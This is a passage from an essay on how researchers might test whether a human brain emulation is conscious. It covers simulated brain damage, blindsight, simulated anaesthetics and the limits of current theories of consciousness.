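Damage can reveal internal differences that don't show in normal behaviour. In the earlier example of cells A and B, an input of 0.5 always makes the muscle contract, because B fires whenever A doesn't. A model that merges the two cells therefore predicts the movement correctly. But after an experimenter destroys B, the muscle contracts at that input only if A's hidden threshold is 0.3. The merged model can't predict whether the muscle will contract, and it has no separate B to remove.

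A team could simulate many small injuries to an emulation and compare the results with the effects of strokes and other brain damage in people. Blindsight would be an especially useful case. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can guess what is there far better than chance. An emulation with equivalent damage should also deny seeing anything while guessing well. If it did so without being fitted to such cases, its reports would depend on specific visual processes much as a person's do, not just on whether the information was available somewhere in the system.

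A level 4 model has no molecules for an anaesthetic to act on, so the team must simulate the drug by changing the model's variables. If they base these changes on measurements of single neurons, and the emulation stops responding at about the right dose, it has passed a real test. Adjusting the variables until the emulation stops responding provides no evidence. Neither method tests whether experience requires living cells, because the simulated drug changes only what the model already represents.

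### Applying a human theory to an emulation

A well-supported theory of human consciousness might help us assess internal processing that makes no difference to behaviour. If researchers established that visual experience depends on feedback between particular groups of cells, engineers could look for the same feedback in an emulation. A single device that replaced the whole visual cortex without this feedback would fail this test, however well the patient described colours.

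No theory of consciousness yet has enough support to settle whether an emulation is conscious. Seth says a definitive answer about conscious AI isn't currently possible because researchers disagree about the minimum conditions that are sufficient for consciousness. Schwitzgebel lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, including the unity of experience, its availability for reasoning and report, and some form of self-awareness. He argues that neither introspection nor analysing the concept of consciousness can tell us which are essential, and that scientific theories won't do so soon.

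This uncertainty should matter less for a human emulation than for most AI systems. A chatbot might have some of the features and lack others, so whether it is conscious would depend on which ones are essential. An accurate emulation would probably have all the functional features, because it would copy the organization that provides them in a human brain. A more serious worry for emulation is that consciousness may also require life or neurons, a possibility Schwitzgebel considers separately.

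As with the test of workspace theory, experiments on people can't settle this, because every participant has a living brain. To apply the results to an emulation, researchers must also assume that the right processing would be enough for consciousness without a living brain, which supporters of the hidden-detail hypothesis deny.
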